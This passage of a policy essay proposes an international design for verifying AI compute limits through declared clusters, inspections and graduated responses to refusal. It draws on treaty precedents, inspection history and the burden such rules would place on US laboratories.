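### A design that combines the lines

The lines on cluster size and total compute have different weaknesses, so a deterrer could combine them and reserve its most serious threat for a breach that everyone can see. The design has four rules:

- Owners must declare every cluster above a set size.
- Declared sites must accept inspection.
- No model may exceed a cumulative total of training compute, counted across all sites and stages.
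- Refusing inspectors is itself a breach, whatever the site was doing.

Suppose the thresholds are a cluster size of 10,000 H100s and a training total of 10^26 FLOP. An undeclared cluster just below that size would need about 289 days to reach that total, so inspectors can concentrate on larger sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends first excluding computing that couldn't support a large training run, then checking the rest.

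Inspectors at the declared sites can use company records to add up the computing used across a model's stages, which outsiders can't do. If a company is 5 percent over the line, the two governments can discuss the count. The deterrer no longer has to threaten force based on a satellite image and a guess about utilization.

The design also needs a rule that refusing to stop a run that inspectors have found to be over the limit is the same breach as refusing to let them in. Otherwise, a government could admit the inspectors and let them watch while a company trained a forbidden model.

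The responses could then follow the breach. One possible pairing is this:

| Breach | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| A declared model ends slightly over the limit | The company explains its count and stops training the model | More frequent inspections |
| A company conceals part of a model's training | Inspectors check its other models | A halt to chip sales |
| Officials keep inspectors waiting past a deadline | A warning and a final deadline | Treatment as a refusal |
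| A government refuses inspectors, refuses to stop a run, or hides a large cluster | Broad sanctions | Sabotage, and possibly a strike on the site |

### Making refusal count

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to this design, but two of its provisions would weaken it. The draft gives a government 24 hours to open a suspected site after the treaty's council calls for an inspection. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory by voting no. The draft also lists the articles whose violation can justify force, but omits the inspection article.

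The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Al Ramiah and colleagues take as a model for inspecting sites suspected of exceeding compute limits, has a stronger rule. If one member demands an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. But no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, so a strong right to inspect does not guarantee that governments will use it.

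Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. That would cover the dozen or so alarms in the earlier example, as long as the inspected state couldn't veto an inspection.

Refusal can also be gradual. Iran ended some inspections in February 2021 and removed surveillance cameras in June 2022, and each step left inspectors with some access. A government might admit inspectors to nine of ten halls, or open the building but withhold the records. The deterrer therefore has to list in advance what inspectors may see and how long they can be made to wait.

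Even a plain refusal doesn't determine how the deterrer will respond. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq as a precedent for force. In December 1998, after Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return until 2002. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but the response was sanctions rather than force.

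The Iraqi case is a reason to start with penalties that the deterrer can lift as soon as inspectors return. Bombing may destroy a site, but it may also end the inspectors' access that the red line was meant to protect.

### What the combination fixes

| Test | A compute total alone | The combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary? | Yes | The numbers are, but refusal is not |
| Imprecise? | Partly: what counts as training | Partly: delays and partial access |
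| Unverifiable? | Yes, from outside | Refusal is obvious; small hidden clusters are not |
| Incomplete? | Yes | Yes |

The greatest improvement is in verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who visits every three months could miss an entire 29-day run at a site with 100,000 H100s, so sites would need trustworthy records of their activity between visits.

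*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the computers, but they would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

Hidden clusters are the other gap in verification. Baker and colleagues suggest checking building plans for concealed rooms and asking suppliers of specialized equipment where they delivered it. Ten undeclared sites with 9,000 chips each could together complete the forbidden run in about 32 days. The rules can count linked sites as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to find them.

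The design does little about incompleteness, since a developer can still wait for better algorithms, distill a foreign model or let a finished model use more computing for each answer. As algorithms improved, the limits on both cluster size and total compute would have to keep falling.

The design also does not help a deterrer get inspectors in for the first time, which is the circularity Abecassis identified. Threatening a challenger for refusing inspections it has never accepted is compellence. Once inspectors are working there, expelling them is a new act that a threat can deter, so the threat can protect an inspection agreement better than it can produce one.

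### What it asks of the deterrer's own laboratories

If the US government proposed this design, it would have to accept most of the early burden, because few of the largest known sites are in China. At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, xAI would apparently have to stop training its largest models.

An exemption for American companies would turn the line into a demand that China stay behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that if rivals come to see American possession of powerful AI as a threat to their sovereignty, they may risk nuclear war to prevent it. China is unlikely to open its data centers while American ones remain closed and keep growing.

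American companies would probably resist inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect those secrets. That would make inspections easier to accept but allow more training at smaller sites to go uninspected.

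Private businesses in other fields accept inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Those inspectors work for the American government, but some inspectors of AI computing would come from China or from a body that China helped to run.

The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress wrote the same exception into a law on AI inspections, a president who used it would commit the breach that the United States was threatening to punish.

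It would most likely be invoked at military and intelligence data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks there, but concede that different rules for different sites may look unfair. China would want the same treatment for its own military sites, where a forbidden project would be hardest to find.

The United States has not committed to this kind of restraint. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The combined design could give each government better evidence about the other, but only if the United States let inspectors into its own laboratories.
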